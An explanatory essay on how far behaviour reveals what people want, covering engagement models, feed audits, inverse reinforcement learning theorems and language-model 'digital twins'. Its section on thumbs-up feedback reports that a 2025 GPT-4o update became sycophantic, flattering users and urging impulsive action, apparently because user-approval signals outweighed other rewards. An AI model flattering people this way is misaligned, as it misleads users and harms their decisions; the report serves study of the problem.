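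The model has four quantities. While she is still interested, each item is worth $\bar v$ to her on average. The same time spent elsewhere would be worth $W$. After each item there is a probability $q$ that the reflective self still wants more. And there is a probability $p$ that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness. The expected number of items she views, $T$, and her expected net benefit, $S$, are then

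$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that she wants. The second covers the part after she has had enough, when the impulsive self keeps her there and she loses $W$ with every item. If $S$ would be negative, she stays away and both quantities are zero.

Let $W$ be 1, $\bar v$ be 1.5 and $q$ be 0.9, and suppose the platform makes its content steadily more moreish without improving it:

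| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self ($p$) | Items viewed per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

From the first row to the third, time spent rises by 40% while the benefit falls by 80%. At 0.9, a visit would last 19 items and leave her worse off by 4, so she quits altogether. If the platform measures only the length of visits, every change before that point looks like a success.

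The platform could also have reached 14 items by improving the content. With no impulsive viewing and $q$ raised to about 0.93, visits last 14 items on average and are worth 7. Visit length doesn't distinguish these users from the ones who get a benefit of 1. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company running the platform sincerely wants to make people better off, so the error comes from its theory of behaviour and would remain even if it stopped caring about profit.

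Making content more moreish can benefit the user, up to a point. Suppose that content with a stronger pull on the impulsive self is also more enjoyable, so that $\bar v$ is 1.5 plus $p$. As $p$ rises from zero, visits lengthen from 10 items to about 12 and the benefit grows from 5 to nearly 10. As visits lengthen further, the benefit shrinks, reaching zero at about 24 items, which is the length a platform would choose if it maximised viewing time.

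Return visits are better evidence than long ones in this model, because the reflective self controls them. But they show only that a person expects a benefit above zero, since someone will come back for a benefit of 1 as well as for a benefit of 7.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, but their model can't establish whether they are. The assumption seems right for the chips but is less obvious elsewhere. A man who says he ought to watch fewer comedies may be saying what his friends would approve of, and the hours he spends laughing may accurately reflect what he likes.

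### What users say about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement on Twitter (now X) with users' own opinions. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the site's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the tweets together and asked the user about each one, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

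Users rated the tweets the algorithm chose slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). But they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the other side. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the same algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so for political content at least, time spent and stated preference moved in opposite directions.

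People had chosen the accounts in their chronological feed themselves, yet they rated the feed from an algorithm that learned from their behaviour slightly higher overall. The audit is therefore evidence against using engagement to infer what people want to see about politics, but mild evidence for using it on other topics.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked the same 20 or so tweets by the answers users had given. It was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it removed tweets by the user's political opponents, but hostility towards those opponents hardly fell. The engagement algorithm had picked about half of the available tweets, so there may have been few civil ones from opponents to choose from. Still, ranking tweets by what people say they want may show them fewer from their political opponents.

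*Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports a similar result from a later study of 715 X users. Researchers scored each user's general values with a questionnaire, then scored the posts in the user's algorithmic feed and in the feed of accounts they followed. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them, apparently because people respond more to what they disagree with. General values are a looser measure of what people want than the tweet-by-tweet ratings that Milli and colleagues collected, since someone who values humility may sincerely enjoy watching a boastful boxer.

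Young adults often consume low-quality news content although they prefer better information, according to the University of Maryland's *New Findings on Stated vs Revealed Preferences in Social Media*, which summarises *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026).

Behaviour is also harder to interpret if the feed changes its users. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. What the algorithm had shown those users partly shaped what they clicked on at the end of the seven weeks, so their clicks aren't independent evidence of whether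 it had inferred their interests correctly.

### Feeds that use people's answers

Companies have begun to use users' survey answers in live rankings. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey that asks randomly chosen viewers of Facebook's short videos how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. Meta trained a model to predict the answers, and it was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the company's earlier rule for guessing interests.

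Meta also reports what share of the videos each method marked as matching did match, and what share of the real matches each method found. Together these figures imply that about 39% of the rated videos matched the viewer's interests. A program that always answered "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rule but less often than the new model. The earlier rule was still of some use, since 48.3% of the videos it picked did match, compared with about 39% of all rated videos.

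The new model used behaviour as well as survey answers. Its inputs included the main ranking system's predictions of what each viewer would do, and it learned from the survey which of those actions go with real interest. Behaviour seems to work better here as evidence for predicting an answer than as a target to maximise.

In a test with more than 10 million users, adding the model's score to the ranking raised high survey ratings by 5.4% and cut low ones by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, so in this case satisfaction and use increased together. These are Meta's own figures. The predicted answer is only one of many inputs to the ranking, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a feed ranked videos by stated interest alone.

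The choice of question matters too. For *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked viewers in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers predicted whether people came back the next day better than engagement did, and better than answers about whether the video matched their interests or was worth their time. In a 14-day live test, a ranking that used predicted answers improved engagement and the rate of return. But users' average answers to the different questions correlated at only about 0.6, which suggests the questions partly measure different things. A company that picks the question about returning is choosing the version of stated preference closest to its own interests.

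Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) gave users more direct control in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. People said how much they wanted to see of values such as caring, achievement and novelty, and the researchers reordered their X feeds to match. The new order was almost unrelated to the old one, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Ignoring ties, this means that about 53% of all pairs of posts stayed in the same order, compared with 50% if the feed were shuffled. Participants could usually tell which feed followed their settings, though less easily when they had adjusted several values at once. Recognising a feed doesn't show that they would be glad of it a month later, and these were controlled experiments, not field trials.

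Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a six-month field trial with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. They tested five alternative rankings, which promoted posts that researchers thought would be good for society, such as posts that appeal to both parties, rather than posts that users had asked for. Across the five, people spent 0.32 minutes a day more on X and less on Facebook and Reddit, while reports of good experiences on social media fell slightly. The combination of more time on X and fewer good experiences looks like the pattern in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. But the reports covered all three sites together, so the trial doesn't establish that the people who spent longer on X were the ones who enjoyed it less.

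### Thumbs up, thumbs down

Chatbots also learn from their users, partly through buttons for approving or disapproving of an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

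OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that in the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users.

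An invented example shows how such a signal could change which answer scores higher. A user asks about a weak business plan. On the older signals, a frank answer scores 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. On the thumbs signal, the frank answer scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.77 to 0.54. If it has 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering answer comes out ahead once the weight passes about 43%, even if nobody has decided that flattery is good.

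OpenAI believes something like this happened. Its early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the buttons, so exactly how much they contributed is unknown.

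Before release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went with the users. It had measured their reaction through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. A model trained to win approval will do well on measures of approval, so these couldn't show that anything had gone wrong. OpenAI later said it should have paid more attention to the testers. It also said it would add checks for sycophancy and be willing to block a release even when results from users look good.

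A user who clicks thumbs-up is expressing an opinion, so the click isn't quite revealed preference. But users give that opinion about one answer, seconds after reading it, and only if they bother to click. A man with a weak business plan may sincerely like a chatbot's praise for it and, after losing his savings, wish the chatbot had warned him. Asking people what they think doesn't avoid this problem if the system asks too early.

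### When behaviour is the better guide

Even so, hardly anyone who builds these systems would give up behavioural data, partly because there is so much more of it. Stray and colleagues recorded 84 million likes, shares and similar actions during their trial, but only about 26,000 responses to their three main surveys, and the third survey drew fewer than a quarter as many responses as the first. In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off for AI assistants that adapt to their users, where explicit statements of preference are often highly informative but scarce, so developers fall back on behaviour.

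Another reason to look at behaviour is that people can say they want something without having to act on it. People say they would pay more than they actually do, and many who seem willing in a survey to take up a health service never do. They may also describe the person they would like to be. *Alexandria* (2025) tested a browser extension that let people ask for more or less of particular values in their social media feeds. They often asked for more knowledge (72.3%), usefulness (56.8%) and wisdom (54.5%). Some of them surely meant it. But if someone asks for wisdom and then scrolls past it every evening for a month, it would be odd to insist that the request shows what they want better than the scrolling does.

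Behaviour is better evidence of what people want when they have to give something up. If someone spends a week's wages on a concert ticket, they probably want to go, because faking that interest would be expensive. A click takes almost no effort, and a person may watch a video for a minute without ever deciding to. Economists developed revealed preference, the idea that choices show what people want, by studying purchases, and it is much less reliable when designers apply it to scrolling.

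Behaviour is most reliable as evidence of what a person wants when she knew what she was choosing between, had time to think, and has made the same choice often enough to learn how it turns out. It is also more reliable if she had to act against a default, and if nobody was rewarding a system for making her act that way. Weekly grocery shopping meets most of these conditions. A shop with ten years of a woman's receipts can probably predict her next basket better than she can. If she says she dislikes a brand of coffee she has bought every fortnight despite cheaper alternatives, the receipts are the better evidence.

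Few of the conditions hold for the choice the mother on the ventilator faces. She has never made it before, so she has had no chance to learn from the result. The mother's refusal of an operation is the best behavioural evidence her daughter has, because she refused deliberately, against her doctors' advice and with a lot to lose. But that was one choice about a different treatment, and what it shows about her wishes depends on what she believed about the odds. If she told anyone at the time why she refused, that remark could be better evidence than the refusal.

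## What can be proved about reading preferences from behaviour?

The same behaviour can come from different wants, as it did for the two women who refused the same operation. Computer scientists have studied how far this ambiguity goes and have proved some results that hold however much behaviour an observer records.

The field of inverse reinforcement learning studies how to infer an agent's reward function, a numerical score of how much the agent wants each outcome or action, from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a computer searches for behaviour that scores well. In the inverse problem, the behaviour is given as a policy, a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation or how likely each action is.

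*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes two uses of the method, which it compares to revealed preference in economics. One is to copy a skilled performance, and for this the inferred rewards don't have to match what the performer wanted. The other is to learn what a person wants, which requires the rewards themselves to be right.

### Cake and fruit

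Working backwards requires a model of how wants lead to actions. One of the most common is the noisy-rational model, in which people usually choose what they want but sometimes slip, and slip less often when more is at stake. If $R(a)$ is how much a person wants option $a$, the probability that they choose it is

$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta R(a)}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks what they want. At zero they choose at random, and at high values they almost always choose the option they want most.

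Suppose a woman takes cake over fruit 80% of the time. She picks cake four times as often as fruit, so $e^{\beta (R_{\text{cake}} - R_{\text{fruit}})} = 4$, and the gap between the two rewards is $\ln 4$ divided by $\beta$:

| Assumed $\beta$ | Reward for cake minus reward for fruit | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | Cake |
| 2 | 0.69 | Cake, by half as much |
| −1 | −1.39 | Fruit |

All three rows predict the same choices. Recording another thousand dessert choices would measure the 80% more precisely, but it would not provide evidence for one row over another.

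A negative $\beta$ means that she tends to choose what she wants less. This is not so strange for one kind of choice, though it would be bizarre across someone's whole life. For example, she may be on a diet and sincerely prefer to eat fruit, but give in whenever there is cake on the table. The users who kept scrolling on impulse were in a similar position.

Many choices also have later consequences. For these, researchers replace $R(a)$ with the total reward the person could expect from taking the action and then choosing as well as possible. Later rewards count for less, and the discount rate specifies how much less.

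### Ambiguities that do little harm or have a cure

The first two rows of the table differ only in scale. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this kind of ambiguity as superficial. Assigning four outcomes rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 leads to the same decisions as assigning them rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

Scale causes no problems as long as $\beta$ stays the same. Suppose the woman also picks tea over coffee 60% of the time at breakfast. If she is equally reliable at both meals, she cares over three times as much about cake as about tea. If she is half asleep at breakfast and her $\beta$ is a quarter as large, she cares slightly more about the tea. A host choosing one dessert for two guests has the same problem, because the guest who chooses more consistently may be choosing more carefully rather than have a stronger preference.

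Another source of ambiguity is seeing too few situations. Suppose a man always takes the option he likes best. If he takes cake from a tray of cake, fruit and yoghurt, an observer learns that he likes cake best, but not how he ranks the other two. An experimenter can remove the cake and find out that he prefers fruit to yoghurt. To find out by how much, she can score cake at 1 and yoghurt at 0, then offer him a choice between fruit and a gamble with an even chance of cake or yoghurt. If he takes the fruit, it scores above 0.5, and she raises the chance of cake to 75%. Each choice halves the possible range of fruit's score, so ten choices locate it to within about a thousandth.

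Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can change an agent's environment, such as a psychologist who redesigns a mouse's maze. They prove that if she can freely decide what each action leads to, a small (logarithmic) number of environments is enough to recover the reward function as fully as anyone could. If she has to pick from a fixed list of environments, choosing the most informative one at each step is close to the best possible strategy. Neither approach can rule out that the agent has no preferences, because such an agent could behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with strong preferences. Amin and Singh accept this limitation and only require their method to succeed when the agent does have preferences.

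Their proof also requires the agent to behave optimally. Without that assumption, observing the agent in new situations no longer helps to identify its preferences. A woman who wants fruit and has a $\beta$ of −1 will choose in the same way as a woman who wants cake and has a $\beta$ of 1, on every tray and every gamble an experimenter could offer them.

### Any want fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved how serious this problem is. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The planner produces the person's policy $\pi$ from the reward function, so $\pi = p(R)$. The observer sees only $\pi$ and has to recover both $R$ and $p$.

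Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so a lack of data isn't the obstacle. A planner is a procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, and for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. It produces the same policy whether the reward function represents a love of cake, a hatred of cake or an overriding wish to collect stamps.

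Some of these accounts are more believable than others. The theorem shows only that our reasons for believing one and dismissing the others must come from something other than the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann relate this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

The theorem also covers speech, because saying something is an action. If the woman tells a friend that she prefers fruit, the friend learns what she wants only by assuming that people tend to report their preferences accurately. That assumption is usually safe, but recording more of her remarks doesn't prove it.

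The next step is to ask how badly an assistant could do if it knew nothing about how wants and actions are related. Regret is the difference between the reward a person could have had and the reward they get. Write $\sigma$ for the assistant's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals:

$$\max_{R}\ \text{Regret}(\sigma, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\sigma',\,R}\ \text{Regret}(\sigma', R)$$

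The right-hand side is half the worst regret any policy could cause under any reward function. Whatever the assistant does, it causes at least that much regret under some reward function compatible with everything it has observed.

In the dessert case, suppose rewards run from −1 to 1. The worst mistake is to serve a dessert worth −1 when the other is worth 1, for a regret of 2. An assistant that always serves cake, or always serves fruit, risks the full 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, half the maximum, and no strategy has a lower expected regret in the worst case. Because the bound describes only the worst case, it gives no reason to think that an assistant would usually do this badly.

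### Why simple explanations don't solve the problem

Scientists often find that many theories fit the same data, so they prefer simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this rule does not work for inferring preferences from behaviour. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

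They construct three pairs that fit any behaviour and tell an observer nothing useful:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and produces the observed behaviour | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
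| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to avoid everything she does and fails every time |

The three pairs in the table are about as simple as any planner and reward function that fit a person's behaviour can be. Running a fitting planner on its reward function produces the behaviour, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Each pair in the table consists of that program plus a few extra lines.

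A similar argument applies to the sensible account of a person, in which she has recognisable wants and familiar weaknesses. A second account can reverse the sign of every reward and add a planner that reverses the signs again before it acts. This account predicts the same behaviour and is only slightly longer, but it attributes to her the opposite of everything she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account takes one character to write and every other account is very long. The proofs therefore apply to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code, and how little is a matter of judgement. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones still does not make Occam's razor sufficient to pick out the sensible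 account, though their argument for this is only a sketch.

Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so Occam's razor would reject it. A sensible account has to specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment they describe, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures, between people and within one person. A sensible account has to settle such questions, and each answer adds information that the behaviour does not contain.

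This conjecture is open to doubt. A physicist could describe the world as one long list of events with no laws, but the list would be far longer than the laws and starting conditions that generate it. Similarly, if wants and a planner generate human behaviour, the shortest program for that behaviour may contain both, and the sensible account could be as simple as any other. That would weaken the case against Occam's razor but not remove it, because the account with every want reversed is always about as simple as the sensible one, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either one.

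Evidence about how someone reaches a decision might help identify their preferences when behaviour alone can't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, he has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this game. If we could see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, we would know which one she had. But we would first have to know which activity in her brain represents "Bob will probably win", and that needs interpretation too.

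### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers assume some model of how preferences lead to behaviour, and the model is always partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) remark in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete model would settle many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. An approximate model would be good enough if small errors in it caused only small errors in the inferred preferences.

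In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate prove that an analyst who uses the noisy-rational model with the wrong positive $\beta$ will still rank all possible policies correctly. If the analyst only needs to know which actions are best, the model can be wrong in more ways, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and takes the best ones most often. By contrast, a model that assumes people always choose optimally tolerates no error.

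Errors about the discount rate, or about what the person's actions lead to, are more serious, because either one removes the guarantee that the best policy under the inferred reward function is also best under the true one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that even a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee nearly correct results. Skalse and Abate had supposed in 2022 that it would.

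Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. The distance between the true and the inferred reward function can reach about 0.5, no matter how small the error in the discount rate is. They describe reward functions that far apart as nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated. This slightly overstates the difference, because a distance of 0.5 in their formula is an angle of 60 degrees, and unrelated functions would be at 90.

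An invented example shows how a small error about how much someone discounts the future can lead to a large error about what he wants. A man doesn't care whether he takes a course. One reward function that fits his behaviour gives the course zero. Another gives it −95,000 this year and +100,000 next year. If next year's rewards count for 0.95 of this year's, the second function also values the course at zero, so an analyst who assumes that figure can't tell the two functions apart. If the true figure is 0.96, the second function makes the course worth +1,000, which would far outweigh his feelings about small things such as cake. An analyst who had settled on that function and later corrected the figure would wrongly conclude that he was desperate to take the course.

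Nobody would seriously attribute rewards that large to an indifferent man. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding implausible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true function isn't excluded too. The theorem therefore shows that behaviour and a good model aren't enough by themselves, but not how far wrong an analyst with sensible expectations about what people want would be.

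Skalse and Abate also prove that two nearly identical policies can come from nearly opposite reward functions. In the dessert example, a woman who takes cake 50.1% of the time prefers cake under the noisy-rational model, while one who takes it 49.9% of the time prefers fruit. The result is less serious than it sounds, because both women are almost indifferent and wouldn't much mind getting the other dessert. The distance measure doesn't depend on how strong a preference is, so a mistake about a trivial preference counts as much as one about a vital preference.

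### Wanting one thing now and another later

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, in which a reward $t$ steps away is weighted by $\gamma^t$ for a fixed $\gamma$. Someone who discounts this way never changes their mind merely because time has passed. Experiments suggest that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, which drops steeply at first and then levels off.

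*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a man considering a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the results 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with $k = 1$, the three steps have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, and buying looks worthwhile. Once he is a member, exercising is the first step and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so he would rather go home.

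What he does depends on how he handles the conflict. If he sticks to his original plan, he buys the membership and exercises. If he doesn't foresee the change, he buys it but goes home instead of exercising. If he does foresee it, he never buys it. The same reward function produces all three behaviours. An observer who assumes exponential discounting can explain the second only by concluding that he made a mistake or that he enjoys paying for memberships.

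Knowing exactly how he discounts would not settle the matter. Compare him with a second man who likes owning a membership and mildly dislikes exercise. Neither man foresees his change of mind:

| | Man who wants to be fit | Man who likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward for the results | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, as he sees it beforehand | 1 | 1 |
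| Value of exercising, as he sees it once he is a member | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan if every step had equal weight | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

Going home is worth zero to both men. They assign the same values to their options at each decision, so they behave identically, and under the noisy-rational model they also make mistakes equally often. But a friend who wanted to help should make the first man go to the gym and leave the second alone.

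Skalse and Abate prove that, even with unlimited data, an observer may be unable to work out what a person would do if they discounted the future differently. This can happen in any situation that has a definite end and in which the person's actions affect what comes next, except in special cases where the person's actual discounting and the alternative agree over the first step. This is a serious limitation, because people who want help with saving, dieting or exercise often want to follow the plan they would make if the present didn't weigh so heavily.

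### Building known biases into the model

One response is to model people's weaknesses. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Their method estimates preferences and biases together by calculating how likely many combinations of the two are to have produced the observed choices. It could infer that a man who keeps buying gym memberships and going home instead of exercising may want to be fit.

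Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested many biases from psychology and found that the wrong model of a person's biases can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards, but a more accurate model reduces them. They also show that a bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer. In one of their examples, getting a reward means risking a fall into a hole. A rational person keeps away whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference, but an optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers.

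But the observer has to know that she is optimistic. If he assumes she is rational, he will misread how much she wants the reward or how much she minds falling. The two men in the gym example behave identically, so an observer would need to expect in advance that more people want to be fit than enjoy owning a membership. Someone also has to decide what counts as a bias. A man who always chooses the sofa over the gym may be failing to do what he wants, or he may want to spend his evenings on the sofa. Psychologists can measure how steeply he discounts the future, but they can't tell from that whether he is making a mistake.

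### Learning the bias from data

Another response is to have a computer learn people's biases instead of relying on a list from psychologists. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tested this by training a neural network to imitate a person's planner. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the person's preferences than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network only approximated a planner, and replacing an exact planner with an approximate one harmed the estimates more than learning the bias improved them.

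Better networks might reduce that loss, but the computer would still need assumptions, because it has to learn both a planner and a reward function from behaviour that fits many combinations of the two. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two ways to start. One is to assume that the person's planner is close to noisily rational, which rules out accounts in which the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want. The other is to train on tasks in which the researchers already know what the person wants.

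The second approach works well in simple cases. Suppose the woman who likes cake also chooses between sums of money that differ by a dollar, and takes the larger sum 73% of the time. If a dollar counts as one unit of reward, her $\beta$ is about 1, and her 80% preference for cake is worth about $1.39 to her. This estimate assumes that she wants the extra dollar and that she chooses desserts as reliably as money. The second assumption fails if she is on a diet.

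### How people manage it

The theorems apply to human observers as much as to computers, yet people work out what others want all the time. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, showed people animations of a figure moving towards one of several possible goals and asked which one it was aiming for. Their answers closely matched a mathematical model that infers the goal from the route, assuming that figures move fairly efficiently. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People Learn Other People's Preferences Through Inverse Decision-Making*, found that when people saw someone choose between sets of items, their judgements about what the chooser liked fitted a similar model, which infers preferences by assuming that choices are roughly rational.

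These experiments show that people draw such inferences in an orderly way, but not that the inferences are correct. The researchers compared participants' judgements with a model's, because an animated figure has no real wants to check them against. When researchers have checked inferences against the person's own answers, as with relatives predicting treatment choices, people have done much less well. Everyday cases are probably easier. Almost anyone who saw a man running towards a bus stop as the bus pulled in would realise that he wanted to catch it.

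People often agree about what someone wants, even though the person's behaviour fits any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by arguing that observers add similar assumptions to what they see. They call these normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. One of them may be that other people are much like ourselves, which surrogates rely on when they project their own wishes onto a patient.

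### What an assumption can and can't do

None of these replies refutes the theorems, because each relies on something besides behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few minimal assumptions about planners and wants would let an observer infer the rest from enough data.

The assumptions can be quite weak. For the woman with the cake, it is enough to assume that she usually takes the dessert she wants more. Choosing cake 80% of the time then shows that she prefers it, whatever the value of $\beta$. Most people would accept this assumption about most desserts, partly because they know that they themselves tend to choose what they want. A similar assumption is much less plausible for a smoker who has tried to quit four times, or for employees who keep a default pension contribution.

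However, an inference can't be more certain than the assumption behind it. Suppose an observer has no idea whether a diner prefers cake to the other dessert on offer, and thinks there is a 5% chance that she tends to choose against her own preference when cake is available. After seeing her take cake 80% of the time, he should be 95% sure that she prefers it. After a thousand more choices he should still be 95% sure, because the same choices are equally likely if she prefers cake and tends to follow her preference, or prefers the other dessert and tends to choose against it.

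If she then tells him that she would rather eat fruit, and he thinks that people are right about such things 90% of the time, his confidence that she prefers cake should fall to about 68%. That one remark changes his confidence more than watching her choose a thousand desserts could. The calculation also assumes that he can trust what she says to some degree and that her errors in speaking are independent of her errors in choosing.

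## How well do language models predict what a particular person would say or do?

A language model that has read a long interview with someone, along with their answers to other survey questions, can predict about 73% of their answers to a well-known American survey. Always guessing the most common answer would be right 59% of the time, and people repeat about 80% of their own answers two weeks later. The predictions are much less accurate when the questions have little to do with what the model has read. For choices that involve real money, reading the interview hasn't improved the predictions at all.

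An observer can't infer what someone wants from their behaviour without making assumptions about people. A language model learns such assumptions from its training text, in which people often explain what they want and why. Researchers test whether these assumptions fit a particular person by comparing the model's predictions with what that person says or does.

### How researchers build a twin

To make a digital twin, researchers usually put all the information they have about a person into the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers. The model doesn't change, so researchers can use the same one as the twin of many people by giving it a different prompt for each. Alternatively, they can fine-tune a model on information about some people and those people's answers to the target questions, then test it on people left out of the training.

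The prompt must not contain the answers to the test questions, so Park and colleagues removed each survey question from the prompt before asking it. When they asked about a personality trait, they removed every question about that trait. They also compared every survey question with every interview question (54,694 pairs) and dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled something in the interview.

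Even so, the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, the survey asks whether people have a supervisor at work, and a man who mentions in his interview that he is a full-time student probably has no job and therefore no supervisor. For roughly half the questions, the interview contained neither an answer nor a basis for inferring one, and the model had to rely on what similar people tend to say.

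### Answers to survey questions

Park and colleagues published a first version of their study in 2024 and a much revised one in late 2026. They recruited 1,052 American adults, who each spent about two hours talking to an AI voice interviewer. The interviewer asked fixed questions about their lives and views on society, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test, played five games for money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

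In the revised version, the twins run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each method predicted a participant's exact answers to 150 GSS questions. The last column shows how much each method closed the gap in accuracy between always guessing the most common answer and using participants' own retest answers.

| Method | Correct | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | |
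| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0% |
| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Twin with both | 72.8% | 67% |
| Smaller open model, fine-tuned, with both | 75.2% | 79% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The twin with both kinds of material reaches 92% of people's own consistency (72.8 divided by 79.5). But predicting the most common answer reaches 75% on this measure, so it is more useful to say that the twin closes about two thirds of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency (13.5 of 20.2 points). The 2024 version reported 85%, based on interviews and an older model, and the equivalent figure is now 87%.

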